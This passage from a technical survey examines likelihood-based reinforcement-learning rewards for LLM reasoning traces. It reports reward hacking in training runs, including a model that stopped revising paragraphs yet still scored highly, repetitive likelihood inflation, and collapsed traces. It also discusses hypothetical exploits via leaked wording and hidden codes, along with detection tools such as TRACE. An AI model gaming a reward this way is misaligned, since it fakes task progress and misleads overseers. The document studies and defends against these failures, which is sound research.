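Their third remedy was a warm start to prepare the model to answer after a trace. They collected traces from the untrained Llama model and fine-tuned it to predict the reference proofs that came after them, but not the traces themselves. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the traces still shrank, but settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning and was no better.

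*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to produce correct labels, without a likelihood reward. Its reasoning collapsed after about 70 steps. When the researchers rewarded length directly, the model wrote repetitive nonsense up to the context limit, and its accuracy collapsed. When they penalised deviations from a target length, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. They concluded that a trace should earn credit for length only if its final answer is correct. A chapter has no correct answer, but a developer could similarly reward a plan's length only when the plan makes the published chapter easier to predict.

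### Possible explanations

The early correlation explains why the traces shrink, but not why they recover on mathematics and stay short on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses but say they have no complete explanation.

One possible explanation is that long traces take longer to train. All tokens in a trace share one reward, so it is harder to tell which tokens helped when the trace is long. Short traces would then look better early in training, until the long ones caught up. The researchers point out that this doesn't explain why whole-answer probability causes no dip on mathematics, and that it implies length penalties should have helped.

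The other hypothesis is that the model reasons internally while it processes a long answer. A proof of several hundred tokens gives it many steps of computation to do this, while a short numerical answer gives it very few, so a written reasoning trace is more valuable there. One suggested test uses datasets whose answers range gradually from short to long.

A simpler reason may be that the scoring model predicts each token of a proof after reading all the correct steps before it. The reference text therefore supplies much of the reasoning that a trace could have provided, whereas a bare numerical answer supplies none. The same would apply to a novel, where the first page of a chapter already reveals much of what a plan could say about the scene. This is an inference from how the reward works, and none of these experiments isolates the effect.

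The researchers also considered whether the fitting term, which trains the policy directly on the reference text, was overpowering the reinforcement of useful traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In its experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on examples without traces quickly made reasoning models stop producing complete, non-empty traces, and measures of the final answer largely did not show the loss. Excluding selected tokens from the training loss preserved much of the reasoning. But those experiments are an imperfect comparison, because the fitting term always places a trace before the answer. Collapse also occurred in *NOVER*, whose policy update has no fitting term, so that term cannot be the only cause.

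### Longer training with JEPO

Tang and colleagues had a better result on proofs. They trained Llama models with JEPO's multi-sample objective on proofs from a collection of 58,088, keeping a tenth for testing. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO gave the held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a better value. The results are shown only as curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

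Their training differed from the runs that collapsed in several ways:

| Setting | Runs that collapsed | JEPO's original runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 3 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
| Prompts per update | 8 | 128 for the smaller model, 64 for the larger |
| Traces per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.001 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that JEPO's original runs lasted about ten times as long. When they tested JEPO's reward in their own setting, Llama ended up with 34-token traces on proofs, longer than with the other successful rewards, but the perplexity was still 3.04. They conclude that reinforcement learning may beat fine-tuning on long answers with far more computation.

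JEPO's implementation also includes a format penalty of 10 for any response that lacks the phrase "the final answer is". Tang and colleagues found that smaller penalties made training less stable. They also excluded badly formatted responses from the likelihood part of the update, so a good likelihood score could not compensate for a broken format. Neither measure requires the trace to be any particular length, and an almost empty one can still end with the right phrase.

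JEPO depended heavily on the fitting term. When the researchers reduced its weight from about 1 to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model improved much more slowly. When they removed it, the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. The researchers suggest that traces for proofs tend to be high-level outlines, so the model must still work out most of the proof as it writes it. A model trained only to write better outlines does not get better at writing the proof from them.

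The result is encouraging, but it does not show whether the reasoning caused the gain. JEPO samples four traces per proof, so each pass through the data takes more compute than a pass of fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also measured only the likelihood of reference proofs, because even frontier models at the time were poor judges of long answers. If removing the trained model's traces hardly changed that likelihood, most of the gain would have come from training on the proofs.

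### A reward with several safeguards

*NOVER* takes a different approach to keeping reasoning at a useful length. Its reward starts from a modified perplexity. Let $\bar{\ell}$ be the average log-probability per token that the scoring model gives the reference answer after reading trace $z$. The modified version is

$$P_r = e^{-\bar{\ell}/N}, \qquad N = \max(1,\ 1+\log|z|)$$

where $|z|$ is again the length of the trace. Without $N$, this would be ordinary perplexity. The factor is meant to reduce perplexity's bias with respect to trace length, but it also gives long traces a large advantage. If the logarithm is natural, $N$ is 6.30 for a trace of 200 tokens and 6.99 for one of 400. The longer trace therefore gets a better score unless the average log-probability of the answer is at least 11% further below zero. If that average is −1 after the shorter trace, the longer one can afford to lose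 0.11 nats per token. In VR-CLI, a gain of only 0.02 nats per token earns the maximum reward.

The method then converts the scores into ranks, which makes tiny differences in score count as much as large ones. For open-ended tasks, the best of $n$ valid traces gets a reward of 1, the next gets $(n-1)/n$, and so on down to $1/n$. For tasks with objectively correct answers, only the best trace gets a reward.

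An efficiency reward favours traces that are both shorter and better. For each trace, it is the share of the other traces in the group that are longer and also have a higher $P_r$. A short trace gets nothing for being short unless it also beats a longer one. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{format}}=1]\,(R_{\text{rank}} + R_{\text{efficiency}})$$

The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and answer are inside the correct tags and 0 otherwise. A response with broken tags gets no reward, however good its reasoning score would have been.

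Suppose the policy writes four correctly formatted traces for an open-ended task:

| Trace | Length (tokens) | Average log-probability | Ordinary perplexity | $P_r$ | Rank reward | Efficiency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | −1.10 | 3.00 | 1.170 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| B | 200 | −0.95 | 2.59 | 1.163 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| C | 50 | −1.05 | 2.86 | 1.238 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
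| D | 5 | −1.08 | 2.94 | 1.513 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Trace B correctly ranks first because it makes the answer most likely. Trace A ranks second because it is the longest, even though it makes the answer least likely. The efficiency reward helps B, which is shorter than A and has a lower $P_r$. C and D also predict the answer better than A and use far fewer tokens, but the efficiency reward does nothing for them because the length factor has already ranked them below A.

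Two further safeguards, scoring-model updates every 100 steps and a KL coefficient of 0.1, limit how far the policy and the scoring model can move apart. The coefficient is 100 times JEPO's and 100,000 times VR-CLI's.

### What each safeguard fixed

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers behind *NOVER* trained versions with some of them missing and tracked the length of the responses.

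Training with only the format and rank rewards and a frozen scoring model failed in two ways. Some runs ended in overlong, garbled responses that broke the required format, which the paper calls reasoning explosion. In others, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as one keyword naming the academic subject of the question. The paper attributes both failures to the frozen scoring model.

Updating the scoring model at intervals helped a great deal, although the responses still occasionally exploded in the end.

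The researchers then tested the efficiency reward with the rule that badly formatted responses get zero reward, apparently without updating the scoring model. Training could now partly recover from a failure, because broken responses no longer earned reward and the policy had an incentive to try others. But it kept failing and recovering, which wasted computation.

With the full method, the researchers report more than 200,000 steps without the reasoning shrinking to nothing or growing without limit. Response length changed only when the change improved the results.

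The ablation supports using the safeguards together, but it does not show what each one does alone. The efficiency reward and the format rule were added in the same run, so either could have produced the recovery. The frozen scoring model may also be less responsible for the failures than it appears. The length factor consistently rewards writing more, which could contribute to explosions in length. It should also discourage very short traces, but it has no effect on their ranks once every trace in a group is equally short.

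Runaway length can have other causes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a reward for the likelihood of the model's own responses raised their average length from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and much of the text was repetition.

### Long traces weaken the signal

A likelihood reward can become less informative as traces grow longer, even if they stay readable. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, measured the probability of the reference answer after traces of different lengths on the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond tests. As the traces grew longer, the rewards for those that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones became more similar. Rewards also varied less among traces for the same question.

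This is a problem for GRPO, which magnifies small differences within a group even when they are noise. Training also tends to lengthen traces, so the signal can deteriorate over time.

Their theoretical explanation starts from an identity:

$$\log P(y \mid x,z) = \log P(z,y \mid x) - \log P(z \mid x)$$

The log-probability of the answer $y$ after trace $z$ is the log-probability of $z$ and $y$ together minus that of $z$ alone. Earlier work found that long texts sampled from one model tend to have similar average log-probabilities per token. If both log-probabilities in the subtraction are close to values that depend only on length, so is their difference, and the content of the trace hardly matters. However, the proof also assumes that the remainder after subtracting these length-dependent values becomes nearly equal for different traces. For traces of the same length, this assumption is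 almost the same as the conclusion, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

Kao and colleagues respond by choosing prompts less likely to produce indistinguishable rewards, and by penalising needlessly long traces when rewards are still close together. Their method beat RLPR, which rewards the average token probability, on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 percentage points. The benchmarks consist of questions with reference answers, so the size of the effect on chapters is unknown. VR-CLI may be partly protected because its scoring model receives only the final plan of about 100 tokens, so longer reasoning before the plan does not lengthen that model's input.

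### Whether thresholds prevent collapse

VR-CLI uses a frozen scoring model and requires a minimum improvement. Its formula suggests that this combination should remove the incentive for the reasoning to collapse, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

An empty plan leaves the scoring model with the same story information as before. The perplexity of the published chapter should therefore stay about the same, for an improvement of roughly zero. This is below the first threshold of 0.05%, so the reward is zero. Suppose the policy writes one empty plan and three that make the chapter harder to predict. GRPO's advantages would depend on how the reward treats the improvements:

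| Plan | Improvement | Using raw improvements | Using ranks | Using VR-CLI's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Slightly harmful | −0.1% | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Harmful | −0.2% | −0.17 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Very harmful | −0.4% | −1.52 | −1.34 | 0 |

With raw improvements or plain perplexity ranks, the empty plan scores highest, so training makes empty plans more common. With the stepped reward, all four plans receive zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If one of the harmful plans had instead produced a 0.6% improvement, it would have received a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of 1.73. The empty plan's advantage would have been −0.58, and training would have made empty plans less likely.

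Subtracting a baseline does not provide this protection by itself, because comparing traces within a group cancels the baseline. In the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, for example, an empty thought can still score higher than a harmful one. Wang and colleagues replace negative gains over an empty trace with zero, which gives empty and harmful traces the same reward, as in VR-CLI. They report that their method resists collapse, but they saw collapse when they rewarded average token probability in the same framework. If those runs also replaced negative gains with zero, that rule alone does not prevent collapse.

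A model could get around such a rule by writing a nearly empty trace, since a single well-chosen word could be enough to reach VR-CLI's first threshold. Gurung and Lapata note that the prompt may also differ slightly depending on whether it contains a plan. A change in wording alone could shift perplexity by 0.05%. Developers can check for this by scoring an empty plan before training. If every plan in a group is empty, the thresholds do nothing to restore the reasoning.

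Freezing the scoring model makes a collapse easier to notice. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models got better at predicting the reference text as their traces vanished, so the reward kept improving. With a frozen scoring model, the policy cannot raise the reward by learning the reference text. If its plans became empty, the average reward would fall to about zero.

Gurung and Lapata's results are consistent with this reasoning. Their trained policy still wrote full plans that improved the likelihood of the published chapters.

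## High reward without a better answer

A policy can write full reasoning traces and earn high rewards while its answers get no better. In most likelihood-improvement methods, the reward depends only on the trace and the reference completion, so nothing measures the quality of the answer the model writes. In VR-CLI, no model writes a chapter during training. In *NOVER*, the policy writes an answer after each trace, but the answer affects the reward only if it breaks the required format.

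Xu and colleagues, who developed DRO, include a short proof of what this means for training. Suppose the policy reads a query $q$, samples a trace $c$ and then samples an answer $y$. If the advantage $A(c)$ depends on the trace alone, the update from the answer tokens averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q,c)\big] = A(c)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q,c) = A(c)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

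For example, suppose that after a trace with an advantage of 1, the model writes a good answer 30% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time. One adjustable number (a logit) controls the choice. Each good answer pushes this number up by 0.7, and each bad answer pushes it down by 0.3. The average push is $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$, so on average, training doesn't favor either answer. The model's answers still change during training, because they depend on the traces and come from the same weights. But they improve only if traces that make the expert's answer more likely also lead the model to write a better answer.

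### A model that stopped revising

In one of DRO's experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a model to revise the scientific paragraphs in ParaRev, using their R3 reward and no check on its answers. In one run, the model learned to return paragraphs unrevised while still earning high rewards. The variety of its output fell to nearly zero after a brief period of exploration.

They explain that when the model fails to find edits that help, making no changes gives the highest reward. This is probably partly because an expert's revision usually keeps much of the original wording, so a trace that plans no changes can make most of the reference paragraph easy to predict.

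GRPO's normalisation makes the problem worse, because it removes the scale of the differences in reward. Suppose four responses all return the paragraph unchanged, and their traces get rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A useless response that scores slightly higher by chance can therefore get as much reinforcement as an excellent revision would in a more varied group.

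Without safeguards, performance collapsed late in training with both R3 and average token probability, and slightly earlier with R3. Stopping training early can avoid this, but only if the developer notices the collapse. Xu and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best validation reward, which can be high even when a model has stopped revising.

### Rubric gates

Their main remedy checks the answers without adding anything to the reward. For each query, a copy of the starting model reads the reference answer and writes up to ten yes/no criteria that a correct response must meet. Xu and colleagues verify that the reference answer meets them all. During training, the same model checks every response in a group of 16, with instructions to answer "No" when in doubt. The group must then pass two gates:

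- **Coverage:** for each criterion, at least one of the 16 responses must meet it.
- **Consistency:** the four responses with the highest R3 rewards must each meet at least 60% of the criteria.

Training skips any group that fails either gate, but the query stays in the dataset and comes up again later. Suppose one criterion requires the paragraph to reflect a section's new position. If all 16 responses return the original text, the group fails the coverage gate. If one low-scoring response makes every necessary change but the top four change nothing, the group passes the coverage gate and fails the consistency gate.

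Xu and colleagues also filter the queries before training. They keep mainly those where the traces make a clear difference to at least some reference tokens, which left 18% of the ParaRev queries. This removes many groups in which normalisation would mostly magnify noise. The table compares these measures by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's:

| Training method | ParaRev win rate (%) | RaR-Medicine win rate (%) |
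|---|---|---|
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| R3 with query filter | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| R3 with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| R3 with both | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Rubric score alone | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 and rubric score added together | 54.6 | 52.1 |

The gates improved the win rate on both tasks but barely helped on legal contracts, where answers are structured data and useful criteria are hard to write. On unseen ParaRev queries, the share of criteria met rose from 46.2% for the untrained model to 81.4% with the full method, although meeting a criterion never earned a reward.

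The gates still let some bad answers through. The twelve responses outside the top four can fail every criterion, and some of them may still get positive advantages. The same model writes the criteria, applies them and supplies the probabilities for R3, so a blind spot could affect all three. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists correlated errors among the risks of feedback that depends less on independent evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R3 could reward flawed reasoning that happens to make the reference answer more likely.

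### Why adding the rubrics to the reward did not help

The last row of the table shows an ungated alternative whose reward is half R3 and half rubric score. It did worse than either signal alone, and the ParaRev model again stopped revising. Xu and colleagues explain that a graded score still lets confident responses with no real revision influence the update, whereas a gate excludes the whole group.

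GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so a rubric score that is the same for every response cancels out. Suppose the four unchanged paragraphs each get a rubric score of 0.1. The combined rewards are 0.4000, 0.4005, 0.4010 and 0.4015, and the advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The rubric therefore has no effect on the groups where it is most needed. If the judge's scores vary slightly at random, normalisation magnifies that noise too. A gate avoids the problem because it checks the group against a fixed standard before GRPO compares the responses with each other.

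Some of the difference between the two versions may come from the rubrics themselves. Xu and colleagues describe the rubric judgements as identical in both versions, but they also say that the reward version used the method and judge from their rubric-only baseline. In that baseline, GPT-5 wrote graded criteria and GPT-4o scored them.

Rubric rewards also encourage the policy to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this even with their stronger verifier, which agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of judgements. Gates should weaken this incentive, because once a group of criteria has passed, a response earns nothing extra when the verifier wrongly passes another criterion in that group. None of these experiments measures that difference directly.

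### Rewarding the likelihood of the model's own answer

The reward can also take the written answer into account by scoring that answer's own likelihood. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, published in October 2026, tests this idea and introduces a method called CALIF. A frozen copy of the starting model measures how likely the policy's own answer is, with no human-written reference completion, so the policy can change the text being scored.

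The study trains models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The program does not check whether the response answers the request. One model trained this way was asked to define four types of musical piece in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. It wrote the four names with the right markers but no definitions. The program passed the response, but a judge model gave it 1 out of 10.

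The researchers use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(c \mid y,x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The program's score, which is the share of constraints met, stands in for the first term on the right. The last term is the same for every response, so the missing term is $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-likelihood of the response given the request without its constraints. The researchers first added this directly. If a response met at least one constraint, they added a bonus of $0.1 \times e^{\ell(y)}$ to the program's score, where $\ell(y)$ is the response's average log-probability per token under the frozen model.

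These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's score only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
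| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The direct bonus made the answers much more predictable and more than tripled their length, while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The researchers call this likelihood inflation. Most of the extra text was repetition. Only 17.7% of two-token sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

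Repetition works because a language model easily predicts a phrase that it has just read several times. Suppose an answer starts with 400 ordinary tokens that average −1.5, followed by 1,200 repetitive tokens that average −0.4. The average for the whole answer is

$$\frac{400 \times (-1.5) + 1200 \times (-0.4)}{1600} = -0.675$$

which is close to the observed value, even though the first 400 tokens are no more predictable than before.

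The bonus was small. At the average log-probabilities in the table, it rises from about 0.022 to 0.051, while the program's score can be as high as 1. But if every response in a group gets the same score from the program, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and normalisation magnifies its effect.

The likelihood bonus caused only part of the loss in quality. Training on the program's score alone had already lowered quality to 2.16 and produced answers that were too short. With the bonus, the answers became long and repetitive instead, and the judge rated them slightly lower.

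### CALIF's bounded range

CALIF rewards responses within a range of likelihoods instead of always preferring higher ones. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen model then scores both as answers to the request alone. These scores, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper limits. If $r$ is the program's score and $\ell$ is the new response's average log-probability, the reward is

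$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response within the range that meets no constraint gets 0. Suppose the limits on average log-probability are −1.8 and −1.0, and three responses meet every constraint. A nearly empty answer at −5 gets 1, a normal answer at −1.4 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.6 gets 0. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no response can earn the bonus, but the upper limit still applies.

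Each limit prevents a different failure. Without the lower limit, very short answers could earn the bonus, and quality fell to 2.16. Answers grew longer and more predictable when the upper limit was removed, and quality fell to 3.51. The exact limits mattered little. When the researchers averaged eight sample responses for each limit and then made the range slightly narrower or wider, quality stayed at 4.04 or 4.00.

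CALIF gives up some constraint satisfaction to preserve quality. Across five model configurations, training on the program's score alone raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, with quality at 4.59. Training instead with a KL penalty strong enough to restore the smallest model's original quality raised its constraint satisfaction only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

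This form of likelihood inflation cannot occur in VR-CLI because the policy cannot make the published chapter more repetitive. But both kinds of reward can increase when text becomes more predictable for reasons unrelated to quality. VR-CLI's reward stops rising at a 2% improvement, but a plan with a suspiciously large improvement still receives the full reward, whereas CALIF gives such outliers no reward.

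### OPERA's reflection reward

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, June 2026) uses a likelihood reward for creative writing in which the model's own answer plays a small part. It returns to using existing reference responses, human-written or otherwise. The method first fine-tunes a model on 20,000 synthetic examples of reasoning full of phrases such as "wait", "but" and "let me think", then applies reinforcement learning with a two-part reward.

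The larger part counts useful reflections. The method divides each trace into steps and measures the log-probability of the reference response after each one. A step counts if it contains one of the set phrases and makes the reference response more likely than it was after the previous step. If $n$ steps count, this part of the reward is $\tanh(n/2)$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off:

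| Useful reflections | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection reward | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The other part is a rank. The model finishes its trace and writes its own answer, and the method then measures the log-probability of the reference response after both. The rank reward is the share of the other responses in the group that do worse on this measure. The total is

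$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{rank}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{reflection}}$$

The cap discourages endless reflection, because a fifth useful step adds almost nothing to the reward. Because the reward counts steps instead of adding up their gains, a step with a huge effect on likelihood counts no more than a step with a small effect. The rank keeps difficult prompts, whose reference responses always have low likelihoods, from distorting the reward. It also limits the influence of extreme values.

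The reward weights cast doubt on Jiang and colleagues' argument that the model cannot gain from empty reflection because the rank reward would penalise it. The reward counts recoveries but does not subtract the mistakes that preceded them. Suppose a trace introduces a bad idea, lowering the log-probability of the reference from −500 to −510, and the next step begins with "wait" and withdraws the idea, which brings it back to −500. A trace that does this twice earns $0.7 \times 0.76 = 0.53$, even if it ranks last in its group. A trace that steadily raises the log-probability to −480 without using any of the set phrases earns only 0.3, even if it ranks first.

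The paper does not report that a model used this possible exploit, but its experiments show a milder problem. When the researchers removed the rank reward and trained only on reflections, one creative-writing score fell below the fine-tuned starting model's. They suggest that the model may have learned to overthink. The full method avoided this decline, but it used only 26 steps of reinforcement learning, which gave the policy little time to find an exploit.

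When the rank includes the model's own answer, that answer only becomes part of the context for scoring the reference response, so the reward still doesn't measure the answer's quality. The answer can make the reference more likely by using the same names, phrases or style, while an excellent story with a different plot might make it less likely. Xu and colleagues tried a similar change in DRO, scoring the reference after the trace and the model's own answer. Without gates, the win rate on ParaRev was 57.5%, compared with 57.8% when they scored the reference after the trace alone.

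Like *NOVER*, OPERA always ranks some response first, even when every response in the group is bad. It has no equivalent of DRO's gates, which skip such groups.

### Guessed, memorised and leaked wording

Failures such as the unrevised paragraphs and the repetitive answers occurred in training runs. The form of the reward also allows other exploits, but these remain hypothetical for models trained to predict long reference texts. The simplest is to include some of the reference wording in the trace.

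The policy might remember a text from its original training. Gurung and Lapata chose recent novels to reduce this risk. The policy might also learn the wording during reinforcement learning if it sees the same prompts many times, since correct guesses earn higher rewards. But VR-CLI's reward has only four possible values, so each reward conveys at most 2 bits, and the rewards for a group of 16 plans convey at most 32. At a perplexity of 20, the exact text of a 2,500-token chapter contains about 10,800 bits. Even if the policy used every bit, which is impossible in practice, it would need more than 300 visits to the same chapter to learn the text from rewards alone. It could learn a surname or a distinctive object much sooner.

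Methods with a fitting term carry a greater risk because they train the policy directly on the reference text. The policy uses the same weights to write its reasoning traces, so if it has memorised the text, it could begin to recite it there. Testing on new prompts would reveal this. VR-CLI's plans also improved predictions for novels the policy had not trained on, which memorised wording from the training books cannot explain.

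Guesses that suit almost any text are harder to detect this way because they also work on new prompts. For instance, a plan could list common scene details or imitate the usual style of a novel. To counter this, the contrastive reward in Gurung and Lapata's later work subtracts half of the improvement on an unrelated chapter.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large improvement in likelihood as evidence of cheating. A refiner model rewrites a question so that a solver model can solve it, and the refiner receives a reward if the solver's answer is correct. A judge model also measures the perplexity of the correct answer before and after the rewrite. If the perplexity falls by more than a set proportion, the refiner receives a penalty, because the rewritten question probably reveals the answer.

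This is nearly the same quantity that VR-CLI rewards, with the opposite sign. Both approaches can make sense, because a rewritten question should not contain its answer, while a plan is supposed to contain information about the chapter. But no perplexity score can distinguish a plan that anticipates a scene from one that happens to repeat its wording. A developer could at least read the plans that produce the largest improvements.

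### Information that readers cannot see

A trace could also help the scoring model through a code or an odd pattern of words that means nothing to a person. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) study a set-up where this would be especially useful, because the model reads a question, writes a trace, and then has to predict the answer from the trace alone. They call this Markovian because the prediction depends only on the current state, which is the trace. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the correct answer after its trace, minus the log-probability an untrained copy of the model gives that answer after its own trace.

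Hiding the question forces the model to put everything it needs into the trace. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%, while a version that could still see the question reached 63.3%. The model's predictions also depended more on the trace after this training. On a Wikipedia continuation task, corrupting 20% of the trace reduced the log-probability of the real text by 0.235 more in the Markovian model than in the ordinary one.

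The model could hide the answer or the question in a code. Viteri and colleagues rely on a length limit and a KL penalty to discourage this, since a strange code would be improbable under the original model. They also tested whether other models could use the traces, and found that over a Llama model's training on GSM8K, its traces became more helpful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 too. GPT-2 is too small and old to decode anything sophisticated, so the useful information was probably in ordinary language.

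This is good evidence against a private code, but it does not rule out leaked answers, because a trace that stated the answer would help every model. It also does not show that the trace describes how the model reached its answer. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the trace contains enough information to predict the answer. They did not test whether people could follow the traces.

VR-CLI has less protection from its KL penalty, which is 100,000 times weaker than theirs. Its frozen scoring model also helps, because it never learns to read a new code, as an updated or self-scoring model might. Hiding the story information from the scoring model would create a new problem, because a plan could then get a large reward just by copying the synopsis.

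*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes hiding a known message in ordinary text from reasoning covertly in text that looks innocent. The researchers found the second much harder for models to learn, whether from examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To exploit a likelihood reward, a model would need only the easier skill, because a few hidden words could be enough to help predict a chapter. But the model has no reason to hide those words, because plain words earn the same reward. In earlier experiments where models learned to encode messages or reasoning, researchers trained them against a monitor that penalised certain text. Without such a monitor, a model is more likely to produce strange phrases that raise the reward than to deliberately conceal information.

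Developers could look for such phrases by cutting reasoning traces short. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) introduced a test called TRACE, which stops a model at several points in its reasoning, makes it answer and measures the reward. A model that has found a shortcut can usually earn the reward early. In one experiment, the prompt for a math problem contained the correct answer disguised as an ID number. TRACE identified the resulting shortcuts almost perfectly, while a model that read the full reasoning missed many of them or raised false alarms.

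TRACE has been tested only on mathematics and programming, but it would be easy to adapt to VR-CLI. One could cut a plan off after each sentence and measure how much of the likelihood improvement remains. If a stock opening phrase produced most of the gain, the rest of the plan would be adding little. An early gain would not prove cheating, though, because a good plan might give its most useful information, such as the thief's identity, in the first sentence.

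## How well the reward agrees with readers and judges

Gurung and Lapata tested whether training with VR-CLI leads to better chapters by asking readers to compare generated chapters. Readers favoured those produced with the trained planner, but the study was too small to support firm conclusions. Most later tests of likelihood rewards on stories used language models as judges.

### The reader study

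The annotators came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. All spoke English as their primary language and worked in creative writing. They read the story information followed by two versions of the next chapter, then gave a preference or called a tie on plot, characters, creativity, development, language use and overall quality. Each comparison took about half an hour, and the researchers kept only annotators who spent enough time and wrote reasonably detailed justifications.

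The study compared four systems built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base model wrote chapters directly from the story information. The untrained planner wrote a plan first, as did the trained planner, which had undergone reinforcement learning with VR-CLI. The fourth was fine-tuned on published chapters. For each pair of systems, the researchers drew five chapters at random from each of the four test novels, which gave 20 comparisons, each judged once.

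They summarised the results with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength $s$ and sets the probability that readers prefer A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

For a single pair of systems, with ties left out, the best estimate of this probability is simply A's share of the wins. The trained planner beat the base model 13 times, lost 4 times and tied 3 times, so its preference probability is 13/17, or 76.5%. The paper reports percentages both with and without ties, which is enough to recover the counts:

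| Dimension | Trained planner against base: wins–losses–ties | Preference (%) | Trained against untrained planner: wins–losses–ties | Preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 13–4–3 | 76.5 | 11–6–3 | 64.7 |
| Creativity | 13–3–4 | 81.2 | 12–5–3 | 70.6 |
| Language use | 12–3–5 | 80.0 | 10–7–3 | 58.8 |
| Development | 9–8–3 | 52.9 | 10–5–5 | 66.7 |
| Plot | 9–8–3 | 52.9 | 10–6–4 | 62.5 |
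| Characters | 7–8–5 | 46.7 | 8–5–7 | 61.5 |

The trained planner's lead over the base model came from creativity and language. The two were about even on plot and characters, where one would expect a plan to help most. Length does not explain the preferences, since the trained planner's chapters averaged 1,480 words and the base model's 1,487.

The fine-tuned model did worst, losing to the trained planner 18 times out of 20. The researchers had to use software to cut off the worst of its repetition before showing the chapters to readers, so the result is stronger evidence that this baseline was broken than that planning helped.

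In early trials, readers always preferred the published chapter to a generated one, so the researchers stopped collecting those comparisons. The study shows which of several systems readers liked best, but all of them wrote far worse than the novelists.

### What 20 comparisons can establish

The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 wins out of 17 is 50% to 93%. The trained planner is probably better than the base model, but its advantage could be tiny or very large. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of having a plan.

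The comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of training, and its result is weaker. The trained planner won 11 out of 17, and the interval for its win rate runs from 38% to 86%, which easily includes 50%, or no difference. If readers' true preference for the trained planner were 65%, a study would need about 85 untied comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

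A larger study shows how much sample size matters. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on screenwriters' preferences and compared story models on 300 prompts. Readers preferred the story model trained with this reward in 66.8% of cases and one trained with a conventional reward model in 20.9%. Excluding ties, they chose the first model 76% of the time, almost the same as the 76.5% preference for the trained planner over the base model. But the interval is narrower, at 71% to 81%, if each prompt received one judgement.

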